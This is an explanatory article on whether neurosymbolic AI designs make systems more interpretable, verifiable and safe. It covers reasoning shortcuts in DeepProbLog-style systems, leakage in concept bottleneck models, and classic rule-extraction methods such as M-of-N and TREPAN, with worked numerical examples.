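# Whether neurosymbolic designs make AI more interpretable, verifiable and safe

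## Neural and symbolic components, and three claims about combining them

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with programs that apply stated rules to explicit symbols. Its advocates expect reasoning that people can inspect, answers that a machine can check, and behavior that stays within set limits. Critics reply that the neural network remains as hard to understand as any other, and that a guarantee covers only what someone has formally specified. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these separate benefits as one. The position of the neural network in a system largely determines which of them the system can offer.

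A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network may recognize faces or, if it is a large language model, continue a text word by word. What it has learned is spread across all the weights, which number in the trillions in the largest networks, and no single weight represents a fact or a rule. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of symbolic methods for explaining networks, describes the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver of DeepMind admitted he had "no insight" into the choice until a much later analysis.

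A symbolic component holds its knowledge as discrete items that a person can read, such as *smoker* or *age over 60*, and draws conclusions from them by stated rules. Examples include logic programs, solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and proof checkers, which test whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show its user which rules had led to a diagnosis, but people had to supply those rules. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes symbolic AI as severely limited by "brittleness" when information is incomplete, and by the amount of computation it needs in complex surroundings. Neural networks are attractive partners for symbolic components because they handle noisy and partial data well.

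A specification is a formal statement of what an output or a behavior must satisfy. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples that a system must never enter an unsafe state, or must reach a desired state within a given time. Engineers write such requirements in a logic, often one with operators for time, or as a set of tests if the system is an ordinary program. Proving anything about a system requires a specification, because a proof needs an exact statement to establish.

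### Where the opaque part sits

The computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguishes six ways of coupling neural and symbolic parts. For questions of trust, three arrangements matter most.

In one of them a network perceives and rules reason. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, illustrate it with a camera in a mathematics department. A network takes the image as input and returns three probabilities: that someone is happy, that they have a coffee, and that they have a publication. A rule then states that happiness is possible only with a coffee or a publication, in symbols happy ⇒ (coffee ∨ publication). De Smet and De Raedt define neurosymbolic inference in general as

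F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

where φ is the rule and ω is one complete assignment of values to the symbols. The logic function l picks out the assignments of interest; here it equals 1 if ω satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The belief function b is the weight the network gives to ω, and the measure m fixes how to add everything up. With three true-or-false symbols there are eight assignments, and the integral is a plain sum. Suppose the network returns 0.9 for happy, 0.6 for coffee and 0.3 for publication, and treat the three as independent. Only one assignment breaks the rule, the one with happiness and neither of its causes. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252, so the rule holds with probability 0.748.

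Anyone can check the arithmetic after the three numbers, but nothing in the system explains the 0.9. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same point about such systems generally in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a workshop of the French research agency CNRS. The trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network arrived at its symbols. It is still useful, because a user who sees that the network has mistaken a menu for a publication can correct that one symbol and run the rules again. However, the user cannot assume that the network's symbol means what its name suggests, since a network can reach right final answers through symbols with unintended meanings (a reasoning shortcut).

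In another arrangement, a network, here called the neural proposer, produces a candidate answer, proof or plan, and a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects it. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, searches for proofs with the help of a network and writes them in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks each step. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists planning systems with the same design. One of them, VeriPlan, combines a language model that writes plans with a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states to see whether any violates the specification.

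In this arrangement, the user cannot see why the network suggested one lemma and not another, but does not need to know this to rely on an accepted proof. A network that proposes poor candidates wastes time, because the checker rejects them, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the checker works.

Engineers can also use a rule to shape a network during training and then discard it. Semantic loss, a method published in 2018, adds a penalty to the ordinary training error, based on the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. For the department camera, the penalty would be −ln 0.748, about 0.29. If training raised the probability to 0.99, the penalty would fall to 0.01. Once the rule is discarded, the remaining network is opaque, with no symbolic trace to read, and nothing prevents it from violating the rule on a new input. Marra and colleagues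 therefore distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it, because a penalty permits trade-offs against other goals.

Some designers, however, build a rule used in training into the network's structure, so that it still restricts outputs at run time. For example, a final layer can assign probability zero to every output that may violate the rule. Chiatti and colleagues also give physical examples, such as networks whose architecture enforces a conservation law. The assurances these networks offer depend on the assumed law being the right one for the problem.

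### Interpretable, verifiable, safe

A system is interpretable if a person can learn why it produced an output. It is verifiable if someone can prove that it has a stated property. It is safe if the system, together with whatever surrounds it, prevents harm in use. Other writers define these terms differently. Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, find little consensus on what interpretability means and note that researchers generally assess it for themselves.

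MYCIN was interpretable without being either of the other things. A physician could follow the rules that led to a diagnosis. Nobody could prove the diagnosis correct, since no formal statement of what ailed the patient existed to prove it against, and a mistaken rule could have done its harm in full view. (Readable rules do make some proofs easy, for instance that the program never recommends two particular drugs together. The property that mattered most to the patient was not of that sort.)

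AlphaProof is the reverse case. Lean verifies that the proof is correct, but Chiatti and colleagues note that the system cannot explain why it proposes a specific lemma. Lean's check does not address safety, since it would also accept a correct proof that a piece of malicious software works exactly as its author intended.

A system can be safe without being interpretable or verified. Suppose a network controls a robot arm that sorts parcels inside a locked cage, and opening the door cuts the power. Nobody knows why the arm takes one parcel before another, and nobody has proved anything about the system, but the cage protects people from injury. Marra and colleagues make a related point, that explanations may be optional where a model is already sufficiently trusted.

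One property can help with another, but not automatically. An explanation may let an engineer find a fault before it hurts someone, and a proof that a robot never exceeds a certain speed is a safety measure if the speed is well chosen. However, Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite research in which explanations improved novices' work with an AI system but not necessarily experts' work. In another study they cite, people making decisions with an AI's help were faster but less accurate when it gave explanations. Unhelpful explanations can also make people more accepting of a system and lead them to rely on it too much.

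### The case for these designs, and the objection

D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, makes the most ambitious case. The proposal is a repeated cycle in which engineers extract a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reason formally about it, and train the result back into a more compact network. The extracted rules can apply beyond the training data. If a network trained on a finite set of images yields the rule that "greater than" is transitive (if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C), that rule applies to towers of blocks of any height and to numbers of any size. Chains of such rules also hold over any number of steps, whereas numerical errors in a network accumulate. D'Avila Garcez expects the approach to bring safety through "verifiable descriptions of network modules", and better explanations to bring trust.

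D'Avila Garcez calls rule extraction the main bottleneck. For networks the size of large language models, it is "a daunting task, if not impossible", and the proposed workaround is to extract rules from small parts of a network during training. This difficulty also weakens the argument about errors. If the extracted rules only approximate the network, a ten-step deduction that follows them exactly can be wrong about what the network will do.

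Chiatti and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes d'Avila Garcez, argue more broadly that many successful systems are already neurosymbolic. They reach this conclusion by placing existing systems on four scales, for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (the RAIL of their title). They conclude from AlphaGo and AlphaProof that stronger formal assurances need more explicit reasoning. They also find that users can give these systems new lemmas or game rules but learn little about why the systems chose as they did. Their category is very broad and includes networks trained on physical equations and language models that run code, so the success of those systems is weak evidence for the cycle that d'Avila Garcez recommends. They also concede that their treatment is qualitative and still lacks formal definitions and metrics.

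Marra and colleagues make the more practical argument about safety. They distinguish testing a model once before release from checking its outputs whenever it operates. A symbolic layer at run time can restrict, repair or reject an output that fails the specification, and a shield does the same for an agent's actions. They caution that the guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment, that full certification may take too much computation, and that researchers have yet to establish when guarantees on single components extend to the complete system.

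Critics object that the network stays unconstrained in all of these designs. When a network interprets the input and rules handle the reasoning, the rules operate on whatever symbols they receive, so sound logic applied to a misread image gives a wrong answer with a valid derivation. When a checker decides which outputs to accept, it governs only the outputs that reach it. A coding assistant may submit its proofs to Lean but also run commands, pick tools and write messages, and no proof covers those actions unless someone has written a specification for them. Chiatti and colleagues themselves warn that the reliability of language models with tools depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and that both steps are often brittle.

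Adding symbols can even make a system harder to understand. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) argues that complex interactions between the neural and symbolic parts make the network more opaque. The same paper holds that dividing the work cleanly between them can help. In its example, based on the game Pacman, the network only classifies the cells of a grid one at a time, and a symbolic component does the rest. A network with such a narrow task can be simpler, which gives formal methods a better chance of explaining its outputs. Stan and colleagues point out that symbolic form alone does not make something comprehensible. Comprehensibility also depends on size, logical format and how the designers present it. A rule with forty conditions, for example, is explicit but does not help most readers.

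Advocates can reply that nobody needs to constrain the network if every output that matters passes through a gate. That seems right, but only if every route to harm leads through the gate and the specification there describes the harm. A theorem prover comes close to meeting both conditions, since its only product is a proof and the theorem is already a formal statement. An assistant with access to someone's email is much further from meeting either.

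### What researchers have studied

Of the three claims, published research has focused mostly on interpretability. Michel–Delétie and Sarker searched more than 10,000 papers from the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of leading AI conferences. They filtered titles for words such as "symbol", "logic" and "rule", then searched the text for words such as "interpretable", "fair" and "safe". A paper qualified only if symbolic knowledge played an active part in the method and trustworthiness was a central motive. Of the 54 papers that qualified, 52 were about interpretability, one was about fairness and one was about safety in program execution. In the fairness paper, researchers translated people's advice about what a language model was wrongly relying on into logic, then used that logic to adjust the model's weights.

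Michel–Delétie and Sarker offer a tentative explanation for the gap. Safety is broad and overlaps with robustness, and authors tend to name robustness as their goal. The word "safe" also appeared mostly in work on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and they suggest that neurosymbolic methods may be less popular there.

The search probably explains some of the gap too. It excluded papers mainly about robustness. "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding", the 2018 paper that Marra and colleagues cite for shields, has none of the title keywords. The search would have included a similar paper from the years under review only if it used the word "symbol" repeatedly. The count is therefore good evidence that people who described their work in symbolic terms mostly wanted interpretability. It is poorer evidence of how much work existed on enforcing formal safety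 rules, and it doesn't cover systems from the past four years.

The volume of work on interpretability also does not show that people understood the systems better. Michel–Delétie and Sarker found the degree of explainability very hard to quantify or compare, and they point to only five papers with user studies. Papers rarely assessed how well an explanation matched the actual decision. Stan and colleagues, who reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025, still describe studies with human subjects as scarce.

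## Whether learned symbols mean what their names say

A rule that a car must stop for pedestrians protects them only if the symbol *pedestrian* switches on when somebody is in the road. In many neurosymbolic systems, engineers train the network on images and correct final answers, without labels for the symbols in between. They rely on the rules to give these symbols their intended meanings, but the rules often allow other meanings.

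### From images to an answer

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language of the same name that trains networks in this way. The language extends an older logic language in which a programmer can attach a probability to a fact. In DeepProbLog, a network can supply the probability, and such a fact is called a neural predicate. For example, digit(image, 3) holds with the probability the network gives to 3 for that image. An ordinary rule then defines addition: two images sum to Z if the first shows X, the second shows Y, and Z = X + Y.

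To find the probability that two images sum to 8, the program lists every pair of digits that would give 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and runs the network on each image to get ten probabilities. It rewrites the nine pairs as one logical formula and compiles that formula into a diagram of ANDs and ORs. Then it works up from the bottom of the diagram, multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR. The result is

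P(y | x) = Σ_c 1[c and y satisfy K] · P(c | x)

where x is the input, y a possible answer, K the rules, and c one complete assignment of values to the symbols. As in the department camera example, the bracket is 1 for assignments that fit the rules, here together with the answer y, and 0 for the rest. (If the rules allow several answers for one assignment, the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.)

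In a smaller task, each of two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2. Two pairs of digits make the XOR 1. The pair (1, 0) has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the pair (0, 1) has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the answer 1 has probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

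The trace shows that almost all of the 0.74 comes from reading the images as 1 and 0. As with the camera, it does not explain the network's 0.9. The network may have responded to a vertical stroke, the amount of ink, or a smudge that the training images of 1 happened to share. The logic has no access to the network's weights. During training, it only computes how the answer's probability would change with each symbol's probability, and the network uses the result to adjust its weights.

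### Swapped digits and perfect answers

Suppose another network confuses the two digits, so it gives the same images probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 of being a 1. The XOR is then 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.74 again. Further training does not correct the mistake. The probability that the XOR is 1 changes with the first image's probability of being a 1 at a rate of 1 − 2q, where q is the second image's probability of being a 1. For the correct network the rate is +0.6, so training on the right answer raises the first image's probability from 0.9. For the swapped network the rate is −0.6, so training lowers that probability from 0.1, further from the truth.

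After training, the swapped network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The table gives the true result first and the computed result second.

| True digits | Learned symbols | XOR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

Every answer in the XOR column is correct, although none of the symbols are. If an engineer reuses the network for AND, which is 1 only when both digits are 1, it gets half the cases wrong, assuming all four pairs are equally common. Training on the sum would have ruled out the swap, because two zeros would have produced 2 instead of 0. But if the training data contained only pairs with one 0 and one 1, whose sum is 1 either way, training would not rule it out.

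*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of reasoning shortcuts, uses XOR and the sum to show when such mistakes are possible. Let g be the true symbols, β(g) the answer that the rules give for them, and α a function that maps true symbols to learned ones. If β(α(g)) = β(g) throughout the training data, α yields perfect answers there, and it is a reasoning shortcut unless it leaves every symbol unchanged. For a single network that reads one image at a time, there are four possible α: keep the digits, swap them, always return 0, or always return 1. XOR rules out the last two, and the sum rules out all but the first.

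A network that reads both images together has far more possible shortcuts. Of the 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four possible pairs of digits to pairs, 16 preserve the XOR. One of these is the correct reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts. Requiring the correct sum instead still leaves three shortcuts, such as reversing the order of the digits. More data cannot help, because the training set already contains every possible pair. Marra and colleagues give an extreme case in which engineers tell the network only that the digits in two images must add up to the digit in a third, so it can read every image as 0.

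### How often networks take shortcuts

In the best-known example, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should, but it explains a stop for a pedestrian by reporting a red light that does not exist. If the same network were used in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on during an emergency even with people in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops when the *pedestrian* symbol is on would be equally misleading, because the proof is about the symbol, not actual pedestrians.

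Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how often systems learn shortcuts, meaning that they answer correctly using symbols that don't mean what their names say. They tested DeepProbLog, networks with semantic loss, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They trained each kind of system until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect answers. The training data contained every combination of symbols. On the XOR of three bits, every run had learned a shortcut. On the addition of two handwritten digits, 96.7% of runs had learned one with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks.

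When they forced the systems to process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero in every case. (With this design, a swap still gives the right answer in two-bit XOR but not in three-bit XOR, because flipping all three bits changes the answer.) The high rates therefore come partly from a design choice that engineers can avoid when the input divides neatly into parts.

Incomplete training data can bring shortcuts back. In another experiment, the researchers trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They scored the systems by F1, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. When the systems processed each digit separately, DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3.

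A more realistic test used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with four possible actions and 21 concepts, such as obstacles and a clear road. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. For some actions, it assigned the same set of concepts to every scene. Ordinary recognition errors could also lower the concept score, but training with concept labels raised it to 60.5, so the network could have learned the concepts better than it did from actions alone.

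Nobody has a good estimate of how common shortcuts are in deployed systems. Marconato and Morettin concede in their overview that this is hard to gauge, and most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that researchers chose for studying the problem. But according to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), shortcuts can arise in any architecture whenever the rules allow wrong symbols to produce the right answer and the training objective does not measure the quality of the symbols.

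Engineers can check a task for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many exist. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that determines whether there are any, and a second one that adds constraints until none remain. It also shows that checking whether any two symbols can be swapped can miss shortcuts in which three or more symbols exchange meanings in a cycle. Adding constraints is not always possible. For example, when a model learns digits from addition problems, the rule for addition is fixed.

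### A shortcut that researchers could see

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested whether symbolic reasoning makes systems more dependable in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They used Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog that saves computation by keeping only the most probable derivations of each answer. In each task, they compared a plain network with a system that had the same basic network but ended in a hand-written program. They then attacked both with tiny changes to the input, calculated with full access to the model. Attack success is the share of the original accuracy lost to the attack. The ranges below cover different limits on how many derivations Scallop keeps.

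| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, plain | Attack success, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five digits | 0.283 | 0.963–0.968 | 0.991 | 0.104–0.113 |
| Number of 3s and 4s among five digits | 0.975 | 0.981–0.985 | 0.314 | 0.071–0.090 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.772 | 0.708–0.715 | 0.972 | 0.943–0.973 |
| Leaves (LEAF-ID) | 0.863 | 0.809–0.850 | 0.600 | 0.679–0.786 |
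| Spoken words | 0.862 | 0.848–0.877 | 0.664 | 0.810–0.869 |
| Paths between dots (Pathfinder) | 0.726 | 0.727–0.734 | 0.713 | 0.971–0.990 |

Scallop did much better than the plain network on tasks where its program contained exact arithmetic or counting, which the network had to learn from examples. It had no such advantage on photographs, and it was easier to attack than the network on the leaf and speech tasks.

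Pathfinder is the most informative case. The network had to produce 1,024 symbols for possible dots, one per pixel, and 1,984 for possible connections between neighboring pixels. The program then used them to classify the image. When Richards and colleagues plotted the symbols, they found nearly the same pattern in the same place for every image, and it had little to do with the dots and lines in the picture. The model gave its answer by turning a single dot on or off. Its accuracy was as good as the plain network's, so the score alone would not have shown this.

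Richards and colleagues link the shortcut to the system's weakness under attack. This is plausible, but one task cannot establish it, and Scallop was also more vulnerable on the leaf and speech tasks, where they report no shortcut. Their findings about inspection are firmer. They counted a system as more interpretable if it had readable intermediate symbols, so the Pathfinder model qualified even though its symbols were meaningless. But those symbols also let the researchers discover the problem by looking at a plot, which they could not have done with the plain network.

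### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A more direct approach is to teach the network its symbols. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts human-defined concepts from the input, and the other predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person labels the concepts in the training data. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) lists three ways to train the parts: separately, one after the other, or together. Training them together also adjusts the concept predictions to improve the final answer.

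The names are then more likely to be right, but the symbols can carry additional information, a problem known as leakage. One experiment asks a model to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If each concept were a plain yes or no, the two would identify 3s and 4s but wouldn't distinguish between the other digits, so the best possible accuracy with ten equally common digits would be 60%. But the concepts are probabilities. A network could give "is a 3" a value of 0.01 for every 8 and 0.02 for every 7, and the part that predicts odd or even could learn to use that difference. A user would see that both images are almost certainly not 3s, but couldn't tell from these values that the difference between them decided the answer.

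*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this as task leakage, which occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about other concepts. A model can have good concept accuracy and still have either kind of leakage. In the digit example, rounding both values to 0 would give perfect concept labels. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that users cannot treat the values as probabilities that a concept is present.

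Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage* notes that some remains. Rounding can also reduce accuracy if the chosen concepts leave out information the task needs. Some designers therefore let the missing information bypass the concepts through a separate channel. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that such channels are hard to interpret, so the explanation covers only part of the computation. Others replace each concept's single number with a list of numbers, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage.

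The second part can also go wrong, since concept bottleneck models usually learn it from data. Without concept labels, wrong concepts and wrong rules can combine to give right answers. Marconato and Morettin's overview reports that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels help, but a model with accurate concepts can still learn the wrong rule.

### What the remedies cost

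Concept labels are the most direct remedy for ordinary shortcuts, but collecting them takes a lot of work. In the worst case, people must label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. Labels can also worsen performance on the main task. On BDD-OIA, they raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. They did not help with left turns, because the annotators had marked many of the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

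The benefit also depends on the system. In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1. Adding a penalty that spread its predictions over more digits raised the score to 88.0, and requiring the network to reconstruct the images as well raised it to 96.2. With the same combination, the digit score for semantic loss reached only 47.2.

Engineers can reduce the labeling work by giving the network a few typical examples of each concept and having it classify new inputs by their similarity to those examples. Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that this can remove as many shortcuts as full labeling if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. Engineers can also have a large pretrained model write the labels. This takes little human effort, but such models can misidentify even basic visual concepts, and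 the network is then trained on their errors.

Extra tasks worked very well in the 2023 experiments, in which Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few pairs of digits. Its digit score was 0.0 when it learned only their sums, 37.6 when it learned only their products, and 99.8 when it learned both. This approach requires a second set of answers and some care in choosing the task. Their later overview gives an example with two training pairs, 4, 5 and 3, 2, where learning the sum and which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut. The overview recommends the sum and the product instead, but it is not quite right in stating that only the correct reading fits both. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets every sum and product in these two examples right, because neither operation depends on order. Adding the comparison as a third task would remove that swap.

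Processing each object separately needs no labels and eliminated shortcuts in the simplest experiments, but it requires finding the objects first. This is trivial for two digits side by side but difficult in a street scene, where software that outlines cars and people makes mistakes. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead change how the network and the logic connect, by encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix. They find that such choices strongly affect whether a system avoids shortcuts.

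None of this has yet solved the driving problem. The overview compares ten strategies, but researchers had tried only four on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and typical examples, and none of them prevented every shortcut.

If a shortcut cannot be removed, the system can at least indicate which symbols are unreliable. For images of 1 and 0 in the XOR task, a network that did this would give probability 0.5 to the true reading (1, 0) and 0.5 to the swapped reading (0, 1). Many systems cannot represent these probabilities because they treat symbols as independent. If each digit separately has a 0.5 chance of being a 1, all four readings, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), get 0.25 each, and the probability of the correct XOR falls from 1 to 0.5.

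A method called bears gets around this by training several networks, pushing them toward different readings, and averaging the results. Symbols on which the networks disagree are marked as uncertain. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, but each has to be trained. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single, more complex network and performs as well or better. The uncertainty estimates show people which symbols to check, but do not correct them. In experiments, asking annotators to label the most uncertain concepts fixed shortcuts with fewer labels than standard ways of choosing examples.

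People can also correct symbols while the system is running. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes this the main argument for neurosymbolic designs. Yang wants models to have several intermediate points where a person can read a value and change it, with a predictable effect on everything that follows. Yang considers a single layer of concepts insufficient because it shows only one stage of a multi-step computation. In Yang's example, a customer-service agent pauses at the refund amount so that an employee can check it before any money moves.

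Yang holds that symbolic representations are "human-understandable by construction". Shortcuts are a counterexample when a network supplies the symbols, and they can make a user's corrections harmful. Suppose the swapped XOR network reads images of 1 and 0 as 0 and 1, which gives the right answer, 1. If a user notices the first mistake and changes that symbol to 1, the symbols become 1 and 1, which gives the wrong answer, 0. The user has to correct both symbols, or realize that the names are reversed and swap them everywhere. Renaming works only if the network uses a different symbol for each concept, so it can't fix a network that uses one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights.

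Correction also requires someone who can tell what the right value is. An employee can check a refund against the original order. A passenger in a car that has stopped for a "red light" can check by looking out of the window, but only if the car displays its reasons and the passenger has time to read them.

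## How symbolic rules are extracted from trained networks

Rule extraction starts from a trained network and tries to produce rules that describe it, whereas the systems described so far combine a network with rules that people wrote. D'Avila Garcez's cycle of training, extraction and retraining depends on this step. Extraction could also let people inspect networks that already exist.

The two basic approaches are to translate the network's weights into rules, one unit at a time, or to treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its answers to many inputs. Translating the weights can reveal how the network computes an answer. Fitting rules to answers works on any kind of model, but cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same answers in different ways. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive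 Hierarchical Ablation*, note that both approaches often scale poorly. As a network's behavior becomes more complex, the rules either match it less well or become complex themselves, unless they cover only a small range of inputs.

### Reading rules off the weights

A unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. (In most networks the switch is gradual, but the methods below treat it as sharp.) Suppose a unit has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1. Their weights are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2, and the threshold is 3.5. The table gives the total for all 16 possible inputs.

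| Which of a, b, c are 1 | Total if d = 0 | Total if d = 1 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.2 | off |
| a | 2.1 | 2.3 | off |
| b | 2.0 | 2.2 | off |
| c | 1.9 | 2.1 | off |
| a, b | 4.1 | 4.3 | on |
| a, c | 4.0 | 4.2 | on |
| b, c | 3.9 | 4.1 | on |
| a, b, c | 6.0 | 6.2 | on |

The rule "at least two of a, b, c" matches the unit's output exactly. Input d never changes the result, because the total is at most 2.3 when one of the other inputs is on and at least 3.9 when two are.

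Around 1990, researchers found such rules by searching for every set of inputs whose weights were enough to exceed the threshold. Here the search gives three rules: a and b, a and c, b and c. But the number of sets doubles with each additional input, from 16 for four inputs to more than a million for 20, so researchers had to restrict the search, for example by limiting the number of conditions in a rule.

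Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, avoided most of this search by looking for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Their M-of-N method has six steps, shown here for the example unit:

1. Group inputs with similar weights. The method keeps merging the closest groups until all of them are at least 0.25 apart. This puts a, b and c together and leaves d by itself.
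2. Replace each weight with the average for its group. Now a, b and c all have a weight of 2.0, and d keeps 0.2.
3. Remove groups that cannot change the outcome. Together, a, b and c can only contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 0.2 never takes the total past 3.5, so the method drops d. It also drops any group that makes no difference on the training examples.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, since the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on. The example unit does not need this.
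5. Write the unit as a rule with weights: it is on if 2.0 × (how many of a, b, c are 1) > 3.5.
6. Simplify the rule. Since 3.5 / 2.0 = 1.75, at least two of the three inputs must be 1.

Averaging can introduce errors. If the threshold were 3.95, the original unit would switch on for a and c, which total 4.0, but not for b and c, which total 3.9. After averaging, both pairs total 4.0, so the rule "at least two of a, b, c" would be wrong for one of the 16 inputs, and no new threshold could separate the two pairs. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that some differences between the rules and the network are unavoidable in a network of reasonable complexity, unless the rules copy every unit and link. They attribute most of these differences to the combined effect of many small weights that the rules omit.

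The method also needs names for the units, which a network trained from scratch does not have. Towell and Shavlik had names because they started with rules from the biological literature, converted them into a network, trained it on examples, and then extracted the corrected rules. This assumes that training does not change what a unit stands for. They found that meanings were usually stable in their networks, but reasoning shortcuts show that such an assumption can fail badly.

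One of Towell and Shavlik's tasks was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The network had 228 inputs and about 3,000 links. The original rules identified none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples. After training, the extracted rules matched the network's answers on 99% of the training examples, and on 93% in a second DNA task. The extracted set had fewer rules than the original, whereas an older-style search of the promoter network produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. Even so, Towell and Shavlik called their promoter rules "somewhat murky".

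### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed the need for meaningful units with TREPAN, an algorithm that does not use the network's weights. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. Ordinary tree-building programs have less data for each new test, because every branch divides the training examples further, but TREPAN can generate new examples whenever it needs them and run the network to label them.

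The algorithm first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then expands the tree one node at a time, starting where there is most to gain. The priority of a node n is

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs for which the tree already gives the network's answer. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, has a priority of 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, has a priority of 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

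In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing a test. If too few training examples reached a node, it created artificial ones that satisfied the earlier tests on that path. It then looked for the best single-feature test and tried to improve it by adding conditions, either keeping or raising the number that had to hold. For the four-input unit, with all inputs equally common, the search could go from "a" to "both a and b" to "at least two of a, b, c". The examples in each branch would then all have the same answer, so the tree would be complete. TREPAN would have found the same rule as M-of-N without using the weights.

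TREPAN normally ends a branch when there is high statistical confidence that the network gives the same answer for nearly all inputs reaching it. Users can also limit the tree's size, and the experiments set the limit at 15 tests. The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units (units between input and output). Across four tasks, including heart disease diagnosis and the recognition of protein-coding DNA, the trees matched the network's answer on 85.7% to 95.9% of new examples. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and were 91.4% accurate. A standard program that learned directly from the data needed 155 tests and reached 90.3%. The network was 94.1% accurate, so TREPAN's short trees left out some of what the network had learned.

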